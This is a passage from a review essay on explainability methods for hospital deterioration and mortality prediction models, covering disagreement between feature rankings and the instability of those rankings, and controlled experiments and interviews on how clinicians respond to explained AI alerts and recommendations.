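| 4 | Count of breathing-rate readings | Number of vital signs recorded | Number of vital signs recorded |
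| 5 | Diastolic pressure | Lowest oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation |

Feature agreement is the share of inputs that two top-five lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position in both. The SHAP and Deep Taylor lists share oxygen saturation and the number of vital signs recorded, so their feature agreement is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Only the number of vital signs recorded has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is 0.2. The regression and Deep Taylor lists share only oxygen saturation, at different ranks, so their feature agreement is 0.2 and their rank agreement is 0. Brankovic and colleagues describe the agreement as generally poor to moderate across this dataset and another on children's readmissions.

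Near-duplicate inputs make some of the disagreement between rankings look larger than it is. Feature agreement treats oxygen saturation and its lowest value as unrelated inputs, although a nurse would read both as "low oxygen".

The models differ as well as the explainers, so the lists could disagree because the models use different inputs or because the explainers describe the models differently. A follow-up, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), partly separates these causes by applying both SHAP and Deep Taylor to one neural network, of a different design from the earlier one. In the first run, both explainers picked the same five inputs, for a feature agreement of 1. Their rank agreement was only 0.4, because SHAP put oxygen saturation first and Deep Taylor put the number of recorded vital signs first. When SHAP explained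 both the network and the boosted trees, feature agreement was 0.8, rank agreement was again 0.4, and the top-ranked input also differed between the models.

The follow-up did not use rank agreement because the team's clinical collaborator considered it uninformative. Vital signs depend on each other, so two lists in different orders can describe the same pattern of decline. This objection is reasonable when a doctor reads all five entries, but when a hospital texts only one reason, the order determines which reason staff see.

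Models with similar overall rankings can also disagree about an individual patient. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, applied SHAP to four models fitted to the same American intensive care records. Three of the models had areas under the curve between 0.855 and 0.871, and the fourth had 0.816. The global rankings were mostly similar, and three of the four put the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, first. For one patient with a temperature of 40.6°C, two of the models, a random forest and a logistic regression, counted the fever as the second-strongest reason to expect survival. This may reflect a real pattern in the records, for instance if feverish patients more often had treatable infections, but a doctor who saw such a high fever listed as reassuring would have good reason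 to distrust the list.

### Inputs that record care

Length of stay ranks first in two of the three Queensland lists, and every list includes at least one count of what staff recorded. These process variables don't identify a physical problem. They predict deterioration because staff watch and test patients more closely when worried about them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4 on a standard health scale) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

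Hospitals take routine blood samples in the early morning, so a test at another hour often means that someone was concerned about the patient. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which staff order a test can predict death better than the result does.

Some inputs that look physiological may also be process variables. Records of consciousness and oxygen flow were incomplete at Princess Alexandra, so the 2022 model used a yes-or-no input for each, showing whether staff had recorded any value in the past 24 hours. If the later comparison kept that coding, the top two entries in the Deep Taylor list reflect whether staff charted a value, rather than how drowsy the patient was or how much oxygen they needed.

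Process variables also change when hospital routines change. The share of observations with a recent consciousness record was 47% in the 2022 model's training data and 74% in its test data. A model that relied on that input could give two identical patients different scores because one was admitted after charting habits changed. The team found that recording changed again from October 2019, traced this to new procedures at the hospital, and left the last three months of the year out of the test.

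The feature "vital sign frequency" in CONCERN at least suggests that a colleague was concerned about the patient, but a nurse who sees "length of stay" has almost nothing to check at the bedside.

### Checking the first reason against the next red flag

The hospital's system recorded which vital sign raised each red flag, so in the follow-up study Brankovic and colleagues could test the lists against later events. For each of the model's correct predictions, they checked whether the first reason listed was the vital sign that raised the next flag, or a summary of that sign.

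| Method | First reason matched the flag | Alerts led by an administrative input |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, boosted trees | 48% | 37% |
| SHAP, neural network | 69% | 13% |
| Deep Taylor, neural network | 73% | 2.7% |

Length of stay can never match a red flag, because it is not a vital sign. When the team excluded alerts in which an administrative input ranked first, all three methods matched a red flag in 75–80% of cases, so nearly all of the difference between them came from how often length of stay ranked first. A hospital that used the boosted trees and texted its rapid response team one reason per alert would have sent an administrative fact for more than a third of correct alerts.

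The study did not compare its match rate of 75–80% with that of a simple rule, such as naming the vital sign closest to its limit, so the lists may have done no better than a glance at the chart. It also counted the number of readings of a vital sign as a match for that sign, which treats some process variables as physiology. It left out false alarms, where a list of reasons could help staff most. Brankovic and colleagues call the recorded triggers "true causes", but a trigger is only the measurement that crossed a limit, not the underlying illness.

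The methods agreed much less on longer lists. They named the same first reason for 84% of patients, the same top two in any order for 20%, and the same top three for less than 3%. The 84% is hard to reconcile with the table, where an administrative input ranks first in 37% of one method's lists and 2.7% of another's. Those two methods could agree on the first reason for at most about two-thirds of patients, unless the team calculated the figures on different groups.

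The study set three conditions for trusting an explanation. Sufficiently different methods must agree on the important inputs, changing those inputs must change the model's output, and the changed output must match what happens to real patients. The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires evidence about the effects of treatment. In the journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), Brankovic, Cook and colleagues call the explanations "not trustworthy to guide clinical interventions", though possibly useful for finding faults in a model. Two years earlier, the group had proposed the same kind of plot as a guide to treatment, but the later view fits the evidence better.

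### Rankings that repeat the definition of the outcome

The Queensland model predicts a flag that depends on vital signs, and its main inputs are the same vital signs. For example, a low breathing rate unsurprisingly predicts a breathing-rate flag. The importance ranking therefore partly restates how the researchers defined the outcome.

In *Early Prediction of Multi-Label Care Escalation Triggers in the Intensive Care Unit*, Bukhari, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the first 24 hours of data from 85,242 intensive care stays to predict four kinds of deterioration over the next 48 hours. They calculated permutation importance by shuffling each input of their boosted-tree model and measuring the loss in performance.

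| Outcome | Definition | Top inputs and their importance |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney | Creatinine rises by more than 0.3 mg/dL and peaks above 1.2 | Latest creatinine 0.394, average oxygen saturation 0.003 |
| Breathing | Two or more saturations below 90%, or a breathing rate above 30 | Average breathing rate 0.107, highest breathing rate 0.048 |
| Circulation | Mean pressure below 65 or systolic pressure below 90 | Average systolic pressure 0.093, lowest heart rate 0.022 |
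| Nervous system | Fall of more than 2 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, or any monitoring of sedation | Highest heart rate 0.058, lowest oxygen saturation 0.035 |

Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, scores more than 100 times as high as the next input for the kidney outcome. A patient whose creatinine is already 2.0 meets half of the definition before the prediction period begins. Bukhari and colleagues take the match between top inputs and definitions as evidence that the definitions are sound and the model is interpretable. The match shows that the model is not badly broken, but it would have appeared even if the model had learned nothing about why kidneys fail. A doctor who knows the definition also learns little from it.

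Dilution makes the contrast look even larger, because each vital sign's importance was split among three inputs (its average, minimum and maximum), while creatinine was a single input.

The model did not use coma scores as inputs, so the nervous system ranking could not be circular in the same way. Importance in that ranking was lower and more spread out. The ranking may instead reflect treatment. Any monitoring of sedation counts as deterioration, so heart rate and oxygen could be predicting which patients doctors will sedate.

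Transfer to intensive care is a less circular outcome than a red flag, but staff base transfer decisions partly on vital signs. A high rank for breathing rate could therefore mean that fast breathing is dangerous, that doctors respond to it, or both.

### A mistaken claim about correlated inputs

Some medical researchers choose permutation importance because they believe it is robust to multicollinearity (strong correlation among the inputs), which it is not. In *AI-driven integration of imaging and radiology language improves stroke mortality prediction*, Alotaibi, Moustafa and Abualloush (2026) used it to rank the inputs of a model that predicts death in hospital after a stroke. One reason they give for choosing it is that it "is robust to multicollinearity". They add that it isolates the unique signal in each input.

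Ordinary shuffling does neither, as the example with two copies of breathing rate showed. The claim may come from a comparison with regression coefficients, which become erratic when inputs are correlated, whereas shuffling always gives a plausible number. But the stroke model is a logistic regression, so any erratic coefficients would also affect its permutation importance.

The inputs overlap heavily. They include diagnosis codes and eight findings that a program extracted from brain-scan reports, such as dead tissue (infarct), swelling (oedema) and a shift of the brain's midline. A diagnosis code and a scan report can record the same infarct, and swelling often causes the shift. Alotaibi and colleagues shuffled the codes as one input and the findings one at a time. Shuffling the codes lowered the area under the curve the most, by 0.091, followed by oedema at 0.051 and infarct at 0.046.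 Shuffling all eight findings together would have been fairer, and might have ranked them above the codes.

The model also predicted poorly, with an area under the curve of only 0.616, so a ranking of the features it relies on is weak evidence of what matters in stroke.

### Global rankings in the sepsis literature

Most published explanations describe groups of patients, even when the stated aim is to help with individuals. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for adults with sepsis, 64 of which reported a method of explanation, most often SHAP. These methods were usually used to produce a global ranking of features after the model was finished, rather than to explain one patient's risk in a way a clinician could act on. Few studies connected the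 explanations to a treatment decision, a risk threshold or clinicians' behaviour, and only three evaluated a model prospectively.

Among the inputs the studies highlighted most often were age, lactate, organ function and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. This is only narrow confirmation, because 69 of the 75 studies used versions of MIMIC, the database from a single Boston hospital. Rankings from the same hospital's records will tend to be similar, and they will share any quirks in how its staff test and chart. The review covers intensive care, so it shows how researchers use explanations in a neighbouring field, not what ward alerts display.

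### Stability when the data or the model changes

SHAP rankings can change even when the model and the patients stay the same, because the software compares each patient with a random sample of background patients. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew that sample 100 times for a neural network that predicts death from MIMIC-III data. With 100 background patients, the number suggested in the software's documentation, the inputs in the top quarter of the ranking overlapped by about 90% from one draw to the next. Their order was much less stable, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 1 means identical. With 1,000 background patients, the order score rose to 0.66, and the variance of individual patients' SHAP values fell at least fivefold for every input. This instability is therefore easy to reduce with a larger background sample, though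 the calculation takes more computing time.

Importance rankings can differ between models that predict about equally well. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, generated 350 logistic regressions that predicted death in intensive care nearly as well as the best one. Creatinine ranked 13th of 21 inputs on average, but was in the top seven in 19 of the models. The inputs were strongly correlated, and two related blood measures, haemoglobin and haematocrit, ranked lower in those 19 models. The top of the ranking was steadier, and six of the best model's top seven inputs were also in the top seven on average. *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* (2022) extends the method to neural networks and reports only slight differences in ranking.

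Refitting a model to resampled patients is closer to what a hospital does when it updates a score. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) tested this with models that predict opioid use disorder. When SHAP ranked the codes in boosted trees, the top-100 lists from two refits shared about 87 codes on average. Lists from a penalised regression shared fewer, about 82, probably because many of the codes were correlated.

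Some studies report much greater stability. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, the top five inputs stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamples of 165 children. The researchers computed SHAP values for the chosen model on each resample. If they did not refit the model each time, they tested only whether the average SHAP values change with the mix of patients, which is a much easier test to pass.

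Changes to a feature ranking could accumulate over repeated model updates. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, adding a little noise each time. The correlation between the original ranking and the current one fell from 1 to 0.18 by the 31st round, then rose to 0.42 by the 50th. Real hospital data might drift more slowly or differently.

Among studies of ward data, the Queensland follow-up comes closest to testing the effect of retraining. Its team fitted each model five times. SHAP's global rankings stayed largely consistent across the fits, while Deep Taylor's were the least consistent. But only the random steps in the fitting changed between repeats, whereas a real update also brings new patients and perhaps new charting habits. No ward study appears to have compared the feature lists for individual patients before and after such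 an update.

*A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* retrains its model on 100 resamples and counts how often each input stays in the top ten. For an alert, it would be more useful to run the old and new versions on the same month of patients and count how many alerts keep the same first reason. A hospital could do this itself before installing the new version.

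## Controlled experiments on clinicians shown explanations

Tests on hospital records can show that a reason list is unstable or names the wrong vital sign, but not what staff do after reading it. In a controlled experiment, researchers give clinicians patient cases with and without an explanation and compare the responses. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measure. Suppose the nurse of the woman with the new hip sees "breathing rate, pulse, extra oxygen" beside the alert. She may like the list, understand it, trust the model more and agree with the alert more readily. These reactions help the patient if the alert is right, but if it is a false alarm, they make an unnecessary call to the rapid response team more likely. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to measure whether clinicians' decisions are correct, and few experiments do.

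### Five high-risk patients from a ward model

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a ward alert. The team, which includes Churpek and Edelson of eCART, trained a neural network on 284,302 admissions to predict whether a ward patient would die or go to intensive care within 24 hours. The participants were 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role, all from two American academic health systems. Another 23 people started the survey but did not finish it.

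Each participant assessed five patients. For each patient, they looked at a table of readings and ranked the five inputs that best indicated the patient was in danger. They then saw three explanations, one at a time in random order, and could revise the ranking after each.

- The attribution explanation used Integrated Gradients to mark how much each reading had contributed, on charts of the readings over time.
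- The counterfactual explanation showed how the readings would have to differ for the patient to drop out of the high-risk group. In one example, the patient needed a slower pulse, slower breathing, less oxygen and a higher systolic pressure.
- The rule-based explanation listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in the high-risk group, such as a breathing rate above 20 together with a heart rate above 92 and two other conditions.

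| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the predictions" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Inputs re-ranked after each viewing | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The first three rows paraphrase the survey's statements and give average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral and 1 is "agree somewhat". Attributions led on every measure, and each lead was statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as the case and viewing order. But the effects were modest. A trust score of 0.54 is about halfway between neutral and "agree somewhat". When participants rated the three types again at the end of the survey, attributions still had the highest averages, but their leads in trust and understanding were no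 longer significant.

Only the last row records what participants did rather than what they reported. On average, fewer than one input changed place after a participant saw an attribution, and the results varied so widely that most viewings probably changed nothing. The comparison also favoured attributions, which displayed 5.6 inputs on average, while the other two types displayed 3.8. Someone choosing a top five has more reason to revise it after seeing more inputs. The researchers also did not establish which five inputs were correct, so a revised ranking could be better or worse than the original.

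Physicians rated explanations as more important by the end of the survey, with their average rising from 1.50 to 1.89 on the same scale, while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that explanations help physicians with diagnosis and treatment plans but make less difference to nurses, whose work follows protocols more closely. Of the 39 participants, 30 preferred a short list of the most important inputs to a full one, which supports the brief lists that many alerts use.

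All five patients were at high risk. The researchers took cases from the top 5% of predicted risk, altered some readings to raise the risk further, and told participants that the model had flagged each patient. The study therefore cannot show whether reasons help staff reject false alarms, which make up most real deterioration alerts. It also did not measure whether participants would have called for help. If attributions raise trust in every alert equally, they could make false alarms harder to dismiss.

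### Better ratings, similar decisions

According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Diprose and colleagues (2020) surveyed 170 physicians, and 88% preferred AI that could explain itself. Explainability was also strongly associated with physicians' understanding and trust. But Diprose and colleagues did not ask whether the physicians would accept a less accurate model in exchange for explanations. The physicians were judging a hypothetical calculator for the risk of a blood clot in the lung. According to *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, Diprose and colleagues asked what the physicians intended to do with its output and used the answers as a proxy for trust. Such stated intentions are weak evidence of how physicians would use a real tool.

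Two experiments on treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, compared ratings with decisions. The first, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four patients from real records. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to change the intravenous fluids and the vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They treated one patient without AI, one with a written AI recommendation, one with a recommendation and a SHAP chart of five inputs, and one with a recommendation and a chart of alternative treatments.

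The SHAP chart improved clinicians' opinions of the AI but hardly changed their choices. On a seven-point scale, they rated its usefulness 0.83 points higher with the chart than with text alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with each of the three AI displays, compared with 33% when they could not see its recommendation. Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The displays also came in a fixed order, so some of the improvement in ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

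Agreeing with the AI did not necessarily mean making a better decision, because sepsis treatment often has no agreed correct answer and Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose cases where the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done. Participants made the same choice as most senior physicians in 63% of decisions without AI and 50% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

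The chart may also have failed to explain what clinicians wanted to know. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each group. The SHAP chart showed why a patient belonged to a group, but not why that group should receive fluids or vasopressors. One clinician could not see why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would favour fluids, and rejected the advice. Another had expected a different measurement to matter and said they had to "spend a little bit more mental energy" working out where the recommendation came from. A nurse could misread the list of features shown with a deterioration alert in the same way.

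Half of the clinicians adopted parts of the AI's advice, for example by giving the recommended fluids but waiting to start the vasopressor. Another seven showed no sign that the AI had influenced any of their decisions. A single agreement rate therefore does not show how much clinicians varied in their use of the same display.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, ran a larger experiment on the same kind of decision. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses of fluid and vasopressor, and compared doses for the same patients with and without advice. A recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and a recommendation with a list of five inputs shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor shift was the same with and without the list. The doctors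 rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice.

This is fairly good evidence that adding a list of inputs does not always make advice more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about attributions, because the researchers' program ranked inputs by how typical the patient's values were of a group, whereas an attribution ranks inputs by how much they moved a prediction. Several doctors said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. A more plausible list might have influenced doctors more, but this experiment could not show whether that would have improved treatment.

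*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes a later experiment by the same team, in which 19 intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they assessed a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. Each doctor chose doses, saw an AI recommendation on a screen with four explanations, including a feature-importance display, and could then change the doses. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

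Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 gaze fixations per scenario compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. The doctors evidently noticed unusual advice, but the results do not show that they used the explanations to check it. They did not look longer at the explanations they called useful, so the ratings were again a poor guide to behaviour.

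### Over-reliance on wrong recommendations

Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, so to measure it researchers have to include wrong advice and know the correct answer. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) did this in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, using a decision that resembles the response to an alert. They asked 18 doctors, four nurses and a pharmacist whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19.

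The participants used CORONET, a random forest that scores the likely severity of COVID-19 from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge for a score below 1. For the first five patients, participants saw the score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a plot of past patients' scores and outcomes, and a bar chart of SHAP values. Each set included one patient whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home.

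Of the 23 participants, 15 (65%) followed the wrong recommendation shown without an explanation, and 11 (48%) followed the one explained with a SHAP chart. When the recommendation was right, nearly 90% of decisions were correct. The fall from 65% to 48% is poor evidence that the explanation helped, because the two wrong recommendations concerned different patients and everyone saw the cases in the same order.

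The chart was unlikely to expose these errors. Both patients needed admission because of recent chemotherapy, which had caused a metabolic emergency in one of them, but CORONET was built to assess only the severity of COVID-19. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs, so it cannot show a danger that those inputs don't cover. Explanations of ward alerts have the same limitation. If the woman with the new hip had a swollen calf, which can indicate a blood clot, even an accurate explanation could not list it unless calf swelling was one of the model's inputs.

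Participants who agreed with CORONET took a median of 38 seconds to decide with the explanation and 48 seconds without it. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with it and 61 seconds without it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations may increase confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Practice could also explain the faster agreement, because participants always saw the explained cases last.

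Before the experiment, 21 of the 23 participants said that an explanation of each recommendation was important. Seeing an explanation did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or understanding. Thirteen rated their understanding of when and why the model made mistakes the same as before, and four rated it lower.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) ran a stronger test of over-reliance in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients in 17 scenarios, shown in random order. Five scenarios had no advice. The other 12 had advice that the researchers had written to look like a model's output, and a third of it was wrong. Five specialists had graded each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice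 (1).

The advice came with one of three explanations or none. The feature list named four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. Another explanation gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A placebo explanation stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, so the researchers could separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all.

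| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice. Correct advice did not raise their scores significantly, whatever explanation came with it. Wrong advice lowered their scores overall, and they scored significantly below 0.357 only when it came with the feature list.

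Compared with wrong advice that had no explanation, wrong advice with the feature list did not produce a statistically significant difference (the two values were 0.262 and 0.298). The experiment found no evidence that the list protected clinicians from wrong advice, and it leaves open whether the list made them more likely to follow it. The clinicians were no less confident when the advice was wrong, so they could not have relied on their own doubts to recognize it.

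Clinicians' ratings again did not match their behaviour. Those who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in only 5% of cases, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity, yet clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate the advice as more useful. A hospital that surveyed these clinicians could have wrongly concluded that those who rated the tool most highly also followed it most often.

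### Heatmaps and a biased model

The largest of these experiments tested explanations of images. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

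Participants first assessed two patients each without AI and averaged 73.0% accuracy. Each then assessed three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps that coloured the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

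| Model | Change in accuracy, predictions alone (95% interval) | Change in accuracy, predictions and heatmap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The loss of accuracy from the biased predictions is much more certain than any effect of the explanations. With the biased model, heatmaps raised accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They could have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the loss. With the standard model, participants who saw heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than the others, but the intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence of a benefit.

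The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as bone density. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so highlighted bones should have raised suspicion, yet some clinicians still diagnosed it in a patient who did not have it. This is a problem for the FDA's criterion of independent review, because these clinicians could see the basis for the prediction and faced no emergency, but on average, seeing it did not protect them from the model's errors.

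This evidence applies only indirectly to ward alerts, because the task was diagnosis and the explanations were images. A clinician has to work out that a highlighted bone means the model is using age, whereas a list can name age directly. A list might therefore make an irrelevant input easier to notice. The feature list in the antidepressant experiment was easy to read and offered no visible protection, but the features it named were plausible parts of a patient's history. None of these experiments tested whether a nurse would discount an alert if the first reason listed was an input such as "length of stay".

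No direct replication with a feature list appears to have been published, but reviews of related experiments describe a similar pattern. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* concludes that clinicians' performance falls substantially when AI advice is wrong. It found that explanations often increased trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as intended. But they did not always help, and sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

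*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a more favourable experiment, in which explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. However, the review also links this experiment, and two of the other ten in the same group, to over-reliance or related biases. The risk was greatest when explanations seemed very reassuring or when clinicians were short of time, as ward nurses answering alerts often are.

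### Ratings, agreement and correct decisions

| Experiment | Explanation | Clinicians' ratings | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Attributions, counterfactuals, rules | Trust and understanding rose, most with attributions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | SHAP chart | Usefulness and confidence rose | About 42% with or without the chart | No agreed answer |
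| Nagendran and colleagues (prescribing) | Five inputs | Low usefulness | Similar shift in dose with or without the list | No agreed answer |
| Wysocki and colleagues | SHAP chart and plot of past patients | No significant change | Faster when clinicians agreed | 48% followed wrong advice with the chart, 65% without, for different patients |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Four inputs | No significant change | Not compared by explanation | No significant difference from advice alone |
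| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap | Not a main measure | Not a main measure | No significant rescue from biased advice |

Explanations most clearly improved clinicians' ratings, but the experiments that showed this either did not measure whether decisions were correct or had no agreed correct answer. In experiments that scored decisions, explanations had small or uncertain effects. A favourable staff survey is therefore not evidence that a list of reasons makes alerts safer.

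Most of these experiments also asked participants whether they understood the explanations but did not test them, so understanding is harder to establish than the ratings suggest. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* did include a short test, in which groups of nurses and physicians correctly identified what a feature-importance chart showed and which input had an importance of 80%. Even so, the nurses said that nursing staff would probably not use the chart, and participants questioned how anyone would act on it.

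Recent experiments have only partly filled the gap, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a feature list helps ward staff tell true deterioration alerts from false ones. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians to assess SHAP and two alternatives for predictions of which COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, but focused on perceptions and preferences. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separately measured trust, reliance, performance and whether reliance was appropriate. That design suits the problem well, but the participants were ten sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from scans.

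### Unnecessary tests for strep throat

The closest evidence on false alarms comes from patients with sore throats. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that AI support with explanations made screening more accurate. The study compared this support with the Centor score, a simple points-based score like NEWS2, and also measured how often participants recommended a confirmatory test for strep-negative cases.

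| Information shown | Share of negative cases sent for a confirmatory test |
|---|---|
| Centor score | 30% |
| AI prediction with examples | 40% |
| AI prediction with the model's performance figures | 45% |
| AI prediction with feature contributions | 51% |

Participants who saw feature contributions recommended significantly more tests for negative cases than those who saw the Centor score. The three AI displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the AI prediction itself, rather than the feature contributions, may have caused the increase. A hospital that replaced NEWS2 with a machine-learning score and a list of reasons would also struggle to tell whether the score or the list had changed the number of calls. A false alarm would be more disruptive than an unnecessary throat swab, which takes a minute, because a rapid response call takes critical-care staff away from other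 patients.

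## Interviews and surveys of nurses and doctors

Experiments can measure how often clinicians follow an explained alert, but they provide little evidence of what the clinicians were thinking. In an interview, a nurse can say which item on a list she would check first or why she would ignore the list. These accounts can be unreliable because people often misjudge their own habits. In the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

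### Two conflicting lists for one alert

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The team included the Queensland researchers who had earlier found that explanation methods disagree about the same ward patients, and they asked the clinicians whether this disagreement matters. Each clinician looked at a prototype of a tool that predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning alert.

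The prototype showed two patients, each with two lists of three factors from different explanation methods. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, and the second left that sign out. For the other patient, both lists included the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

Rahman and colleagues report that the conflict did not greatly concern participants, as long as the prediction was correct. One senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion in medicine. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff still had to work out what was wrong. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh it with everything else they knew. A wrong list does little harm if the clinician does a full assessment anyway.

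The published counts give less support than that summary suggests. Only three participants said that different explanations could lead to the same decision, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. The counts cover only participants who raised a point in open conversation, so others may have agreed without saying so. Three participants also warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

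The larger limitation is that both alerts were correct. The researchers chose correct alerts to see whether clinicians would dismiss a good prediction because of a faulty explanation. But bedside staff don't know whether an alert is correct when it fires, and most alerts are false.

The choice of list can matter much more when the alert is false. If a mistyped breathing rate sets off the alert, a list that begins with breathing rate leads the nurse to the error, while a list of "extra oxygen, age, length of stay" gives her no reason to check the breathing rate first. Clinicians who accept conflicting lists for a correct alert might object to them for a false one, but the interviews did not include such a case.

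### Physiology and length of stay

Ten of the 14 participants wanted explanations they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine items. A senior nurse said that length of stay adds little because staff already know that patients who stay longer are at greater risk of complications. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) drew a similar conclusion from interviews with ten intensive care and emergency clinicians in Toronto. Their example was age, which is not worth highlighting if it would not change what staff do next.

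Developers could meet this request by retraining the model without length of stay, which might make it less accurate. They could also keep the model and hide length of stay from the screen, which is easier but makes the list misleading. Length of stay often came first in the Queensland team's earlier tests. If a hospital hid it, a vital sign that contributed less would move to the top, and a nurse would reasonably think that vital sign was the main reason for the alert. Rahman and colleagues recommend that explanations focus on physiological trends, but they do not distinguish between changing the model and changing the display.

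### Trust in a score already in use

None of the clinicians in the Australian interviews had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work. Schwartz (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians who had used one, CONCERN, for one to six months. They were eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant. At that time, the screen behind CONCERN's coloured icon showed the relative importance of five factors: the content of nursing notes, how often nurses wrote them, how often staff took vital signs, how often they commented on those signs, and the administration of medication.

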